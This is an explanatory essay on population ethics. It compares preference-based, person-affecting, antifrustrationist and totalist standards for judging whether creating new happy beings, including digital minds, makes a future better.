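# Preference-based standards and the value of creating new happy beings

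## What does it mean to judge a future by people's preferences?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people ever live, who they are and how well their lives go. Most moral comparisons concern who gains and who loses within a fixed population. Population ethics covers cases where one option includes people the other doesn't, and whether the existence of those extra people makes a world better if their lives are happy.

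A preference-based standard ranks futures by how far they satisfy the preferences of a specified group. The existing-people standard uses the preferences of the people alive when someone makes the choice. Newcomers are beings who exist only if someone chooses to create them. They may be humans or digital minds, which run on computer hardware. Arguments about digital minds assume that they would be conscious, or would at least have preferences that matter. Whether any machine could meet that condition is a separate dispute.

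### Wanting as a theory of wellbeing

Philosophers use preferences for two purposes that are easily confused. One is to explain what makes a single life go well. On a desire theory of wellbeing, a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes the popularity of such theories to welfare economics, since pleasure is hard to measure but people's choices reveal their preferences.

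The simplest preference-based standard counts only present desires. But a teenager furious with his mother may momentarily want to shoot himself, and nobody thinks he would be better off for doing it. Desire theorists therefore turned to the satisfaction of desires over a whole life. They then gave extra weight to desires about the shape of that life, to explain why a steady supply of an addictive drug doesn't benefit someone who never wanted to be an addict. Later they turned to the desires a person would have if fully informed.

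None of this settles how to rank whole futures, because a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, as the same article points out. According to totalism, also called the total view, a population is better the greater the total wellbeing of its members. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill 2023) calculates this total by multiplying the number of people by their average wellbeing, so 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5 make equally good worlds. The formula works with any measure of wellbeing that has a zero point below which a life is not worth living, whether the measure is based on pleasure or desire satisfaction. A totalist who uses desire satisfaction will say that creating a new person who gets what he wants adds to the total, just as satisfying someone already here does.

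A person can also accept a preference-based standard for ranking futures while rejecting the desire theory of a good life. She might think that wellbeing consists only of pleasure, but that collective decisions about the future should follow the wishes of the people who are around to be asked.

### Three choices that fix a standard

To turn "satisfy people's preferences" into a standard, we have to say whose preferences count, which of their preferences count, and whether to take those preferences as they are or correct them first.

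The people whose preferences count could be those alive now, everyone who will ever exist, or everyone who could exist. A thought experiment in Tomasik's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) shows why the choice matters. He suggests that nothing matters in a universe of stars and empty planets, because nobody is there to care. If we add Chris, who believes that his one duty is to build domino towers, then building them is in some sense right. If we also add Dorothy, who wants just as single-mindedly to prevent domino towers and holds her belief twice as strongly, it becomes best to prevent them. On this picture, ethics begins when someone with preferences exists. The example leaves open how to treat a Dorothy who would exist only if Chris created her. Tomasik counts the preferences of all organisms, including those that do not exist yet, though he uses this principle to explain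 why a person's later regrets weigh against a present impulse.

Judging a future by the preferences of everyone who will exist is awkward, because who will exist depends on the choice being judged. If we create more beings, there will be more preferences to satisfy. The people alive now are at least the same people whichever option we choose.

Standards can also differ in which preferences they count. Self-regarding preferences are about one's own life, such as wanting health, company, or a house by the sea. Other-regarding preferences are about other people or the world. Tomasik's example is the deep ecologist who wants nature left untouched even where no human will ever see it. A standard can include other-regarding preferences or leave them out, and it can exclude preferences on other grounds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that some accounts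 exclude sadistic preferences, and that some philosophers exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting every blade of grass on the lawns of Princeton.

A standard can also correct people's preferences by using their idealised preferences, meaning what they would want after full information and careful reflection. The *Well-Being* article describes an orphan raised in a monastery who is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, but chooses to stay because he has no idea what the alternatives are like. His actual preference seems a poor guide to what is good for him. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* describes a milder correction, which gives priority to desires about one's own desires, such as an addict's wish not to crave the drug. Tomasik favours full idealisation, but concedes that different procedures for idealising the same person may give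 significantly different results.

A theory of wellbeing and a ranking of futures also differ in how they can use idealised preferences. The encyclopedia article argues that a desire theory of wellbeing should count only desires people actually have, because giving someone a thing she would want if informed, but does not want, satisfies none of her desires. But someone could coherently hold that the best future is the one people would choose after reflection, even if nobody wants it today.

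After all three choices, two technical matters remain, the strength of preferences and their shape. Shulman and Bostrom explain that in the standard mathematical treatment, the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same person's other preferences, so adding up preferences across people also requires choosing a common scale. As for shape, a preference is linear if each extra unit of resources satisfies it by the same amount, and diminishing if each extra unit adds less than the last. The wish for a comfortable home is diminishing, since a tenth house does little for anyone, while the wish for as many happy beings as possible is roughly linear.

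### Interests, wants and neutrality

Totalism counts wellbeing the same whether it goes to existing people or new ones. Chappell and his co-authors point out that, on this view, it is better, other things equal, to create a new person at wellbeing level 100 than to raise an existing person from level 1 to level 100. Many people find that hard to accept. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* states the objection that such theories treat people as mere containers of impersonal good.

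Person-affecting views are the family of views on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Taken alone, that sounds close to a truism. It excludes newcomers once a second claim joins it, namely that nobody can compare a person's wellbeing in a world where she exists with her wellbeing in a world where she does not. Suppose Ann exists in one future and not in another. By the second claim, the future with Ann is not better for Ann. If it is no better for anyone else either, then it is not better at all. (Some writers, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, also speak of "wide" person-affecting views, which do allow reasons to add happy lives. Here the term has the narrow sense.)

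The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the underlying thought in a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, defines this neutrality more exactly as the claim that if two worlds are the same except that one has an additional inhabitant, neither world is better than the other. He allows exceptions for lives full of suffering, which nearly everyone thinks it bad to add, and perhaps for extraordinarily good lives. Between these extremes is a wide range of ordinary lives that, intuitively, it is neutral to add. Neutrality is disputed, and Broome himself ends up rejecting it.

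A person-affecting view resembles the existing-people standard in giving newcomers little direct weight, but it is based on people's interests, meaning what is good for them, while the existing-people standard is based on what they want. For example, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting perspective, which he defines by the interests of existing people, and considers whether to launch a superintelligent AI that might kill everyone. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without the AI, and about 1,400 years if it arrives safely and medicine then keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that the AI kills everyone is below about 97 per cent.

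Bostrom's calculation counts years of life, not what anyone would choose. Many people would presumably refuse a gamble at anything close to those odds, whether from caution or because they want humanity to continue after them. Their refusal counts on the existing-people standard, and it may decide the matter if the group's wishes about others count too.

The gap between interests and wants narrows if one also accepts an unrestricted desire theory of wellbeing. On this theory, satisfying any of my desires is good for me, so if I want distant strangers to exist, an outcome can be better for me because they exist in it. Few people hold a theory this broad, but it shows that the relation between the two kinds of view depends on what counts as good for someone.

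### Two worlds

One example is enough to compare all these standards. In world S, 10 billion existing people have everything they want for their own lives. World L has the same 10 billion people, equally satisfied, plus a trillion contented newcomers who have good lives, get what they want, and take nothing from the existing people. Broome makes the same kind of comparison with one added person instead of a trillion, and he admits that it is implausible for everyone else to be unaffected. The simplification is useful because it makes the newcomers the only difference between the worlds.

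| Standard | Verdict on S and L |
|---|---|
| Totalism | L is better |
| Person-affecting view with neutrality | Neither is better |
| Existing people, self-regarding wants only | Exact tie |
| Existing people, other-regarding wants included | Depends on their wishes about newcomers |
| Existing people, idealised wants | Depends on what they would wish after reflection |
| Everyone who will exist, satisfied wants added up | L is better |
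| Everyone who will exist, share of wants satisfied | Tie |
| Everyone who could exist | L is better, if a possible being's wish to exist counts |

For a totalist, L is far better because its newcomers outnumber the existing people a hundred to one. The two rows for "everyone who will exist" differ because the share of satisfied wants is 100 per cent in both worlds, since everybody is fully satisfied, but the number of satisfied wants is much larger in L.

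Even if neither of two worlds is better than the other, they may not be equally good. Consider a third world, L-plus, that is identical to L except that the newcomers are happier still. L-plus is clearly better than L, because the same people exist in both and some of them are better off in L-plus. If neutrality meant that adding the newcomers leaves a world exactly as good as before, L and L-plus would each be exactly as good as S, and so exactly as good as each other, which is false. This is Broome's argument on a larger scale, and it is why he defines neutrality as "neither better nor worse" rather than "equally good".

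The existing-people standard restricted to self-regarding wants ranks S, L and L-plus equally, because the same 10 billion people have the same wants met to the same degree in each. The three worlds would still tie if the trillion newcomers were miserable, provided their misery affected no existing person's life. Most defenders of person-affecting views avoid that result by holding that creating miserable lives is bad even though creating happy ones is not good.

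The comparison changes when existing people have preferences about L itself. Suppose a billion of them would mildly like the newcomers to exist and the other nine billion do not mind either way. If other-regarding preferences count, L now comes out ahead, but the size of its lead depends on how strongly that billion feel, not on how happy the trillion are. If most people would instead rather keep the galaxy empty, S comes out ahead. If people are divided, we have to weigh one group's preferences against the other's, which brings back the problem of a common scale.

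What people want is an empirical question. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suspect that most people do not want greater scale when it does nothing for existing people. They offer this as a judgement about common intuition, not a measurement.

### Why the question became practical

Ordinary policy has long depended on whether creating new happy people has value. Broome's example is road safety. People saved from a fatal crash often go on to have children, who have children in turn, and the combined wellbeing of these descendants will generally far exceed that of the people saved. Economists who put a value on safer roads leave the descendants out. Broome argues that only something like neutrality about adding people could justify this omission.

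Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, free, wonderfully happy and at peace, with nature restored. They argue that even this could fall dramatically short of what was possible, partly because of its size. They measure value on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The best feasible future is as good as humanity could reach if things went exceptionally well (at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes). A future worth 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. A future's shortfall is the fraction of the best feasible future's value that it lacks, so a future worth 0.5 has a shortfall of one half.

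Digital minds would make it possible to create a world like L with relatively few resources. Shulman and Bostrom observe that software can be copied quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. They expect the cost of supporting such a mind to fall well below that of a human brain and body. They also think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, and so have thousands of years of experience in a calendar year. They conclude that, on a wide range of theories of wellbeing, resources spent on digital minds could eventually produce vastly more wellbeing than the same resources spent on biological humans.

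Engineers could choose such a mind's preferences as well. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one that wants at least fourteen stars to exist, a preference that is already satisfied. If a standard adds up the satisfied preferences of everyone who will exist, and counts preferences of this kind, a warehouse of these minds could score higher than the 10 billion people in S.

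## Why does creating a happy being count for so little on these standards?

A warehouse of minds that want fourteen stars scores well only if every satisfied want makes the world better, wherever the want came from. Many philosophers who judge outcomes by preferences deny that every satisfied want does so. They think a want matters because someone has it and may have to go without, so adding wants doesn't make a world better, even if everyone in it gets everything they want. This is the main reason world L, with its trillion contented newcomers, so often fails to rank above world S.

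### Nobody goes without

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, isolates the reasoning with two buttons. One creates Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. The other creates Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button affects anyone else. In each case, Pummer looks for a particular person with a complaint against the choice. If you don't press Eve's button, she never exists and so has no complaint, but if you press Zeke's, he exists and has a very good one.

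Put in terms of preferences, the argument about Eve runs like this:

1. An outcome is open to criticism only if it leaves somebody's preference unmet.
2. A being who never exists has no preferences.
3. So if we don't create Eve, we leave no preference of hers unmet.
4. So the only possible criticism is that someone else wanted her to exist.

Hardly anyone disputes that a being who never exists has no preferences. The disagreement is about the opening premise. A totalist who measures wellbeing by satisfied wants thinks an outcome can also be worse because it lacks something good. On her view, a world without Eve is worse than one with Eve, even though Eve's absence wrongs nobody. The button story can't persuade her otherwise, because she already accepts that Eve has no complaint.

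Pummer's conclusion is also limited to which acts are wrong, and he declines to rank outcomes. He holds that even if creating happy people on a distant uninhabited planet made the world better, nobody would be under any moral pressure to do it. So one can accept everything he claims about Eve and still believe that L is the better world.

Philosophers call the two judgements together the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have no duty to create happy people for the sake of their happiness, but do have a duty not to create miserable people, because of their misery. Many people find both halves plausible. Pummer concedes that the appeal to complaints may just restate the asymmetry, since Eve, if created, would have as much reason for gratitude as Zeke has for complaint. He replies that many people find it natural to think an act can be wrong because someone could complain of it, but that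 nobody acts wrongly merely by passing up a chance to earn gratitude.

### From happy people to satisfied desires

In 1989 the political philosopher Brian Barry adapted Narveson's 1973 slogan about happy people to desires: "We are in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires" (recounted in Dietz 2023, *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*).

Barry was answering John Rawls, who had charged that anyone who bases value on desires must be ready to abandon attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more satisfaction overall. Barry replied that this assumes we should want as many satisfied desires as possible. On his more modest reading, it is good for a person to get the things she actually wants, and replacing her wants with ones that are easier to satisfy does not get her those things.

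Dietz calls Barry's view reactive. The opposite, proactive view is that acquiring a new desire and having it satisfied makes a person's life go better. This view is quite plausible. If you introduce a friend to a dish or a hobby that she comes to love, you seem to have done her some good. A person who cares about very little seems to be missing something, even if she can get everything she wants.

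Dietz counters these cases with one from the philosopher Christoph Fehige. We paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. She now has one more satisfied desire, but it is hard to see how we have done her a favour. Dietz also argues more generally that a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. Changing our desires to match what the world already contains therefore looks like a kind of cheating, much as it would be cheating to make a false belief true by rearranging the facts.

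These examples all add desires to an existing life, but creating a new person has the same structure. Someone who thinks it is good to create happy people could say that creating a whole person is different from giving someone a pill. But if an extra satisfied desire doesn't benefit Kate, who already exists to enjoy it, we need some explanation of why a thousand extra satisfied desires should improve the world when they belong to a new person.

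### Singer's ledger

Peter Singer was probably the best-known preference utilitarian of the late twentieth century. Preference utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. In *Practical Ethics*, first published in 1979, Singer contrasted the total view with what he called the prior existence view, on which we count only beings who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide.

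The prior existence view counts slightly more people than the existing-people standard, since it includes, for example, a child who will be born next year regardless of our choice. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* classifies person-affecting views by whom they treat as "extra". Presentism treats everyone who does not exist yet as extra, while necessitarianism treats people as extra if their existence depends on our choice. The prior existence view is a form of necessitarianism, and the existing-people standard is closer to presentism.

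One of Dietz's examples favours the larger group. Suppose a hypnotist is about to make a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. You can't stop him, but you can order the book now so that it arrives in time. Dietz finds it hard to deny that you benefit her by ordering it, although she doesn't want it yet. By the same reasoning, if a company is going to switch on a million digital minds whatever we do, what those minds will want matters now, even if we are neutral about creating them.

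Dietz presents the example as a difficulty for the reactive view. If the woman benefits from getting the book once she is bound to want it, then the hypnotist who creates the want and also supplies the book seems to have benefited her too, which the reactive view denies. Singer's image of a moral ledger removes the difficulty. Creating a being with wants enters debits in the ledger, and each debit stands until its want is met. Somebody who meets an existing want therefore does real good, while somebody who creates a want and then meets it only returns the account to where it started.

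The ledger and the prior existence view give different results for Zeke. He exists only if someone presses the button, so his misery doesn't count against pressing it on the prior existence view, which counts only beings who exist regardless. Thornley illustrates the problem with Nikita, who imposes a small cost on existing people to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If extra people don't matter at all, Nikita acts wrongly. Most of us think she acts rightly, and asymmetric views, which ignore only the good lives of extra people, imply that she does. Thornley notes that Singer discussed an asymmetric view in 2011 without endorsing it.

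The ledger gives a reason for that asymmetry, which otherwise looks ad hoc. Each want is entered as a debit, which is cancelled when the want is satisfied. Zeke's wants are never satisfied, so his account ends at a loss, while Eve gets what she wants and her account ends at zero.

Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended hedonistic utilitarianism, on which pleasure and pain are what matter in themselves. Hedonists have little reason to use the ledger. A preference can look like a debt that somebody has to settle, but pleasure doesn't repay anything, so there is no obvious reason why a new being's pleasures should only bring the account back to zero.

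### The satisfaction or the thing wanted

The ledger records whether people get what they want, but a preference-based standard could record something else. *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996) is a dialogue about where the value lies when somebody wants something and gets it. Österberg defends the satisfaction reading, on which the value lies in the preference being satisfied, and Rabinowicz defends the object reading, on which it lies in whatever the person prefers. If I want the rain forests to survive and they do, the good on Österberg's reading is that I got my wish, while on Rabinowicz's it is that the forests survived.

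The two philosophers trace their readings to different pictures of an impartial judge, which van Roojen (1996), in a review of the dialogue, describes as an ideal spectator and an ideal participant. The spectator stands apart from everyone and, out of general benevolence, wants everybody's wishes to come true. The participant takes up each person's point of view in turn and comes to want what that person wants. From my point of view, the forest looks valuable, and the satisfaction of my desire hardly matters.

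McNaughton and Garrard (1996), reviewing the same dialogue, doubt that detachment leads to the satisfaction reading, because they see no reason why a spectator who has stopped caring about anything people want should still care that they get it. They suggest that the reading has a simpler origin in the utilitarian view that what matters is how well people fare, combined with one account of faring well, which is getting what you want. On that account the object reading is not utilitarian, since it uses people's preferences to find out what is valuable and then attaches the value to something other than people's lives.

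The difference shows up in worlds where nobody has the preference in question. For Rabinowicz, value depends on what people prefer in the actual world. If we now want the rain forests to survive even in a future where nobody will care about them, their survival in that future is valuable, although it satisfies no one living there. McNaughton and Garrard imagine a more extreme case, in which we prefer a world without any sentient beings. On the object reading, such a world would be valuable.

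Newcomers count for a surprising amount on the satisfaction reading. Every satisfied preference adds value, so simple addition puts L far ahead of S. A defender of this reading who wants newcomers to count for little has to add something to it, such as Singer's ledger or a rule about whose preferences count.

On the object reading, the newcomers' value depends on what existing people want for its own sake. Suppose the trillion newcomers would all want to compose music that no existing person has any interest in. When we decide whether to create them, that music has no value, because nobody whose preferences settle the matter wants it. But if existing people do want a galaxy full of composers for its own sake, the composers and their music are valuable in themselves, and would remain so even if our grandchildren stopped caring. Likewise, if existing people want the galaxy kept empty for its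 own sake, its emptiness is valuable in itself.

Who "we" are depends partly on whether we create the newcomers. If they come into existence, their preferences are among those people actually have, and they probably want to be alive. So, judged by actual preferences, L looks better than S if we have brought about L, but no better if we have brought about S. Thornley reports the same shift in a person-affecting view called strong actualism, which can imply that we ought to create a person if we do create her and ought not to if we don't.

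One solution is to fix the group in advance, as the existing-people standard does by naming the people alive at the time of the choice. Van Roojen suggests instead dropping the tie to the actual world, so that what is valuable in each possible world depends on what its inhabitants would want under good conditions for judging. The newcomers' preferences then determine what is good in L, which brings us back to whether a world with more preferences in it is better.

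### Antifrustrationism

Fehige gave the most direct answer to that question, and his doctrine comes from inside the preference-based tradition. His paper appeared in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998), a collection that grew out of a 1992 conference. The collection includes a symposium on possible preferences, with contributions by Singer and by R. M. Hare, another leading preference utilitarian. In their preface, Fehige and Wessels say they believe that morality is essentially about welfare and that welfare is all about preferences.

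Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues that, other things being equal, a situation in which a preference exists and is satisfied is exactly as good as one in which the preference doesn't exist. He calls this doctrine antifrustrationism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, a page by a research group that works on preventing future suffering, quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

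The asymmetry between Eve and Zeke follows from two claims. A satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and it is better than a frustrated one. So having no preference is better than having a frustrated one, and it is better not to create a preference that will be frustrated.

Suppose that all desires are equally strong and that we can create one of three people, or nobody. The table compares antifrustrationism with a standard alternative from Chris Heathwood, a leading defender of desire theories. On his view, a life goes better the greater its balance of satisfied over frustrated desires.

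| Option | Satisfied wants | Frustrated wants | Balance of satisfied over frustrated | Antifrustrationist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Create Ada | 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | 0 |
| Create Ben | 999 | 1 | +998 | −1 |
| Create Cem | 100 | 900 | −800 | −900 |

If we go by the balance and treat a life with no wants as zero, creating Ada or Ben is much better than creating nobody. On antifrustrationism, creating Ada makes no difference and creating Ben makes things slightly worse. On both views, creating Cem makes things worse.

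### What the doctrine gets right, and what it costs

Antifrustrationism can explain why it matters what kind of newcomers we create, which the prior existence view cannot. Thornley describes a choice between creating Healthy, at welfare level 100, and Unhealthy, at level 1. Neither will exist unless we create them, so on a simple prior existence view it doesn't matter which we choose. An antifrustrationist will say that we should create Healthy, provided that Unhealthy's troubles consist of unmet wants.

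Pummer gives a planet-wide version of what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Eight billion people can adopt a carbon policy that is slightly worse for each of them, but the trillions who live two centuries from now will have much better lives if they do. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so the people of the distant future will be different individuals if we adopt it. No particular person is better off because of the policy, yet most of us think we should adopt it. Counting unmet wants gives the right result without matching up individuals, as long as the policy reduces the number of unmet wants by enough to outweigh how much worse it is for the eight billion.

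Ben's case is the obvious objection to antifrustrationism. He gets 999 of the 1,000 things he wants and is presumably delighted to be alive, but on this view it would have been better not to create him. No actual human being has ever done as well as Ben. If antifrustrationism is true, every birth in history made the world worse, apart from its effects on other people, and only benefits to other people could justify it.

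The doctrine doesn't imply that anyone should end Ben's life once it has begun, because his death would frustrate his desire to go on living and all his plans. But this reason against ending his life is only as strong as those desires. Dietz lists people who may have no significant desires about their long-term future, among them a newborn infant, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover. If satisfying future desires does them no good, it is difficult to explain what they would lose by dying. The proactive view can easily explain this loss as missing out on all the desires they would have gone on to form and satisfy.

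The scores also give odd results when we compare lives with different numbers of wants. Dora would have nine wants and get none of them. Elif would have 10,000 and get all but ten. Dora scores −9 and Elif −10, so the scores imply that if we had to create one of them, we should create Dora. A defender can reply that a person whose every want goes unmet probably lacks things she wants desperately, like food or relief from pain, and that the strength of wants ought to count. That's a fair reply in most realistic cases, but when the wants really are equally strong, it seems perverse to choose the life in which every want goes unmet.

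The worlds S and L tie exactly if everybody in both gets everything they want, however full the newcomers' lives are. This is how Fehige's doctrine avoids the inconsistency found in looser forms of neutrality. But if each of the trillion newcomers has just one unmet want, L scores −1 trillion and S is far better.

A world with nobody in it has no unmet wants, so it scores zero, which is the most any world can get. The empty universe that Tomasik imagined is therefore as good as a universe full of people who have everything they want, and better than any populated world in which someone is disappointed. This is a claim about which world is better, other things being equal. Fehige's doctrine gives us no reason to bring about the empty world by force, since existing people very much want to live. But it does imply that if the last generation had no wish for successors, nothing would be lost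 when they died childless.

On the scale from extinction to the best feasible future, an antifrustrationist counts extinction as worse only because it would leave wants unmet, mostly those of people who already exist. A future with a hundred billion satisfied people and one with a galaxy of satisfied digital minds can both be at the top of the scale, so a future isn't worse for being small.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight published critiques of antifrustrationism and treats the job of answering them as an open research question.

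### Giving satisfied wants some weight

Many replies begin with Ben and try to make the good in his life count for something. Dietz describes the general reasoning behind this. It is plausible that making someone acquire a frustrated desire harms them, and if so, it is natural to think that making someone acquire a satisfied desire benefits them. Anyone who rejects this symmetry has to explain the difference, and Singer's ledger is one attempt.

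Pummer holds that happiness can count without creating duties. He separates requiring reasons, which can make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can make an act permissible without pushing it towards being obligatory. He illustrates permitting reasons with a case outside population ethics, in which a falling boulder will kill a stranger unless you put your legs in its way. You have a strong requiring reason to save the stranger, but losing your legs gives you a permitting reason not to, strong enough that either choice is permissible.

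Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. The six months give us a requiring reason not to create her, because from her point of view there is something to be said against them. Her 60 years of happiness give us a permitting reason to create her. If the permitting reason is strong enough, we may create Amy, but we never have to. This is close to what many people think about having children. But it gives little support to L, because permission to create a trillion newcomers is not a reason to think that a world without them is worse.

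Thornley distinguishes three degrees to which additional good lives can matter on person-affecting views of this sort. In an example case, Nicholas has a welfare level of 100, and we could create Vivianne, whose life would be very good.

- On very hard views, we may not add Vivianne if that means either creating Mana, who would have a slightly bad life at level −1, or lowering Nicholas to 99.
- On hard views, a good enough life for Vivianne can make it permissible to create Mana along with her, but nothing can make it permissible to lower Nicholas.
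- On soft views, a good enough life for Vivianne can make either of these permissible.

Even on soft views, we are never required to create Vivianne, however good her life would be. On antifrustrationism, which is at the severe end, Mana's unmet wants count against the package, and Vivianne's satisfied wants can't make up for them.

A less familiar option is to revise what counts as a debit. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what is bad for a person if desire satisfaction is what is good for her. The obvious answer is desire frustration, which counts Ben's one missed wish against him. Another is getting something you are averse to. If only the second is bad in itself, Ben's regret that he never saw Venice might not be bad for him, or might be bad only to the extent that it is unpleasant, while Zeke's decades of pain would still be a disaster. Someone who combined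 this view with Fehige's claim that having a satisfied want is just as good as not having the want could avoid condemning Ben's birth. She would still have no reason to prefer L to S, because Ben's life would come out at about zero.

For L to rank above S, satisfied wants must add positive value when they come with a new person. The proactive view gives them full weight. Applied to newcomers, it yields totalism about satisfied wants, which again faces the objections from the cases of Kate and the star-counting minds. An intermediate view could count a satisfied want for a little and a frustrated want for much more.

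Suppose that a frustrated want subtracts 1 and a satisfied want adds 0.01. Ben's life then scores 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, which makes his birth a modest good, while Cem's remains very bad. This compromise looks sensible for single births but not for very large numbers of them. Suppose each of the 10 billion people in S also has 1,000 wants. Frustrating all of those wants instead of satisfying them would lower the total score by 1.01 per want, or 10.1 trillion. Creating about 1.13 trillion people like Ben would outweigh that loss, so it would be better to deny existing people everything they want if that were the only way to create the newcomers.

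As long as Ben's life scores above zero, enough lives like his will outweigh everything that existing people want. Giving newcomers a smaller weight only raises the number needed. If newcomers are to count for something without ever outweighing what existing people want, each additional one has to add less than the one before.

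## How much value is lost if only existing people's wishes are met?

Totalism gives the trillionth newcomer the same weight as the first, so the loss from leaving newcomers out is easy to calculate. Suppose world S holds 10 billion existing people who have everything they want, and world L adds a trillion contented newcomers. If everyone in both worlds is equally well off, S is worth about 1 per cent as much as L, because it has 10 billion people and L has 1,010 billion. To match L, each person in S would have to be 101 times as well off as people in L.

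A trillion was an arbitrary number, though. The real loss depends on how many resources humanity could use and how much value it would get from them.

### A formula for the fraction achieved

On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear views, each parcel of space and time adds to the value of the world independently of the others, so a second galaxy full of flourishing people is worth as much as the first. Totalism is linear in this sense at large scales. The fraction of the best feasible future that a given future achieves is then:

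fraction achieved = share of all resources used × value per unit of resources, relative to the best use

A civilisation that uses half of all resources, and gets a tenth of the possible value from what it uses, achieves 5 per cent of the total possible value and loses 95 per cent. If different groups use their resources differently, we multiply the two fractions for each group and add the results.

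Each value on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale represents a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. The 5 per cent represents a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 95 per cent chance of extinction.

The scale only works for moral views that can rank any two prospects, and that rank them consistently. The consistency conditions come from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk:

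- Transitivity: if A is better than B, it is also better than anything worse than B.
- Continuity: if B is better than C but worse than A, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison never reverses it.

Broome's neutrality fails the requirement that any two prospects can be ranked. Someone who thinks that L is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as S can't assign L a number on this scale. Totalism by itself ranks populations, not gambles, so the formula assumes a totalist who ranks gambles by their expected total wellbeing. Accepting such a scale doesn't commit anyone to always bringing about the best outcome, because they can still think that some ways of getting a better future are wrong.

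### Four futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach or influence. Assuming roughly 100 billion stars per galaxy, that is about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

| Future | Share of resources used | Value per unit, relative to the best use | Fraction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia within one solar system | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ | At most 1 | At most 5 × 10⁻²² |
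| Ideal society across the whole Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 8 billion people who own 2.5 galaxies each | All | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The same owners, after giving 1 per cent of everything to newcomers | 1 per cent for newcomers, 99 per cent for owners | 1 for newcomers, 0.001 for owners | 0.011 |

In a simplified comparison of moral views, Moorhouse and MacAskill assign the common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people a value of 0.0001 on an unbounded view, using that figure to represent any tiny positive number. Counting stars gives a far smaller number. Their Milky Way figure assumes that nobody would otherwise put the remaining galaxies to extremely good use.

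If existing people owned the whole affectable universe and achieved 0.1 per cent of the maximum possible value, a figure assumed for illustration, the shortfall would still be 99.9 per cent. Giving 1 per cent of the galaxies to newcomers who live the best lives those galaxies can support would add 1 per cent of the maximum, about ten times what the owners get from the other 99 per cent. This is why splitting the galaxies between standards looks attractive to anyone who gives totalism some weight.

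### Owning everything and making little of it

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider dividing space resources equally among everyone alive, which would give each person 2.5 galaxies. They observe that many of these galaxies would go to people who have no use for them. Most of what people want for their own lives has diminishing returns, and a comfortable life takes a minute part of one galaxy. The owners might leave the surplus stars alone or turn them into monuments. Owners with linear wants, such as a wish for as many copies of themselves as possible, would be exceptions.

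Even owners who want to do something worthwhile with their galaxies may fall far short of the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the value of different uses of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are vastly better than nearly all the others. City sizes and personal wealth follow distributions like this, and experiences may too. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement could be a planet that lasts for ages or a short experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. An owner who picks an ordinary pleasant use will probably get a small fraction of the value that the best arrangement would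 yield.

The survey is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet, and the authors call such work preliminary. They also argue that being unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed is enough to make one's expected distribution fat-tailed, which gives the conclusion some support even if one gives the survey little weight.

Their toy model illustrates a similar point by treating the value of a future as a product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, each a random number between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A single factor near zero brings the whole product close to zero, even if the others are high.

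People living in such a future need not mind any of this. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could engineer their own preferences, and those of their offspring, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. By a standard that counts only satisfied preferences, that future would look excellent.

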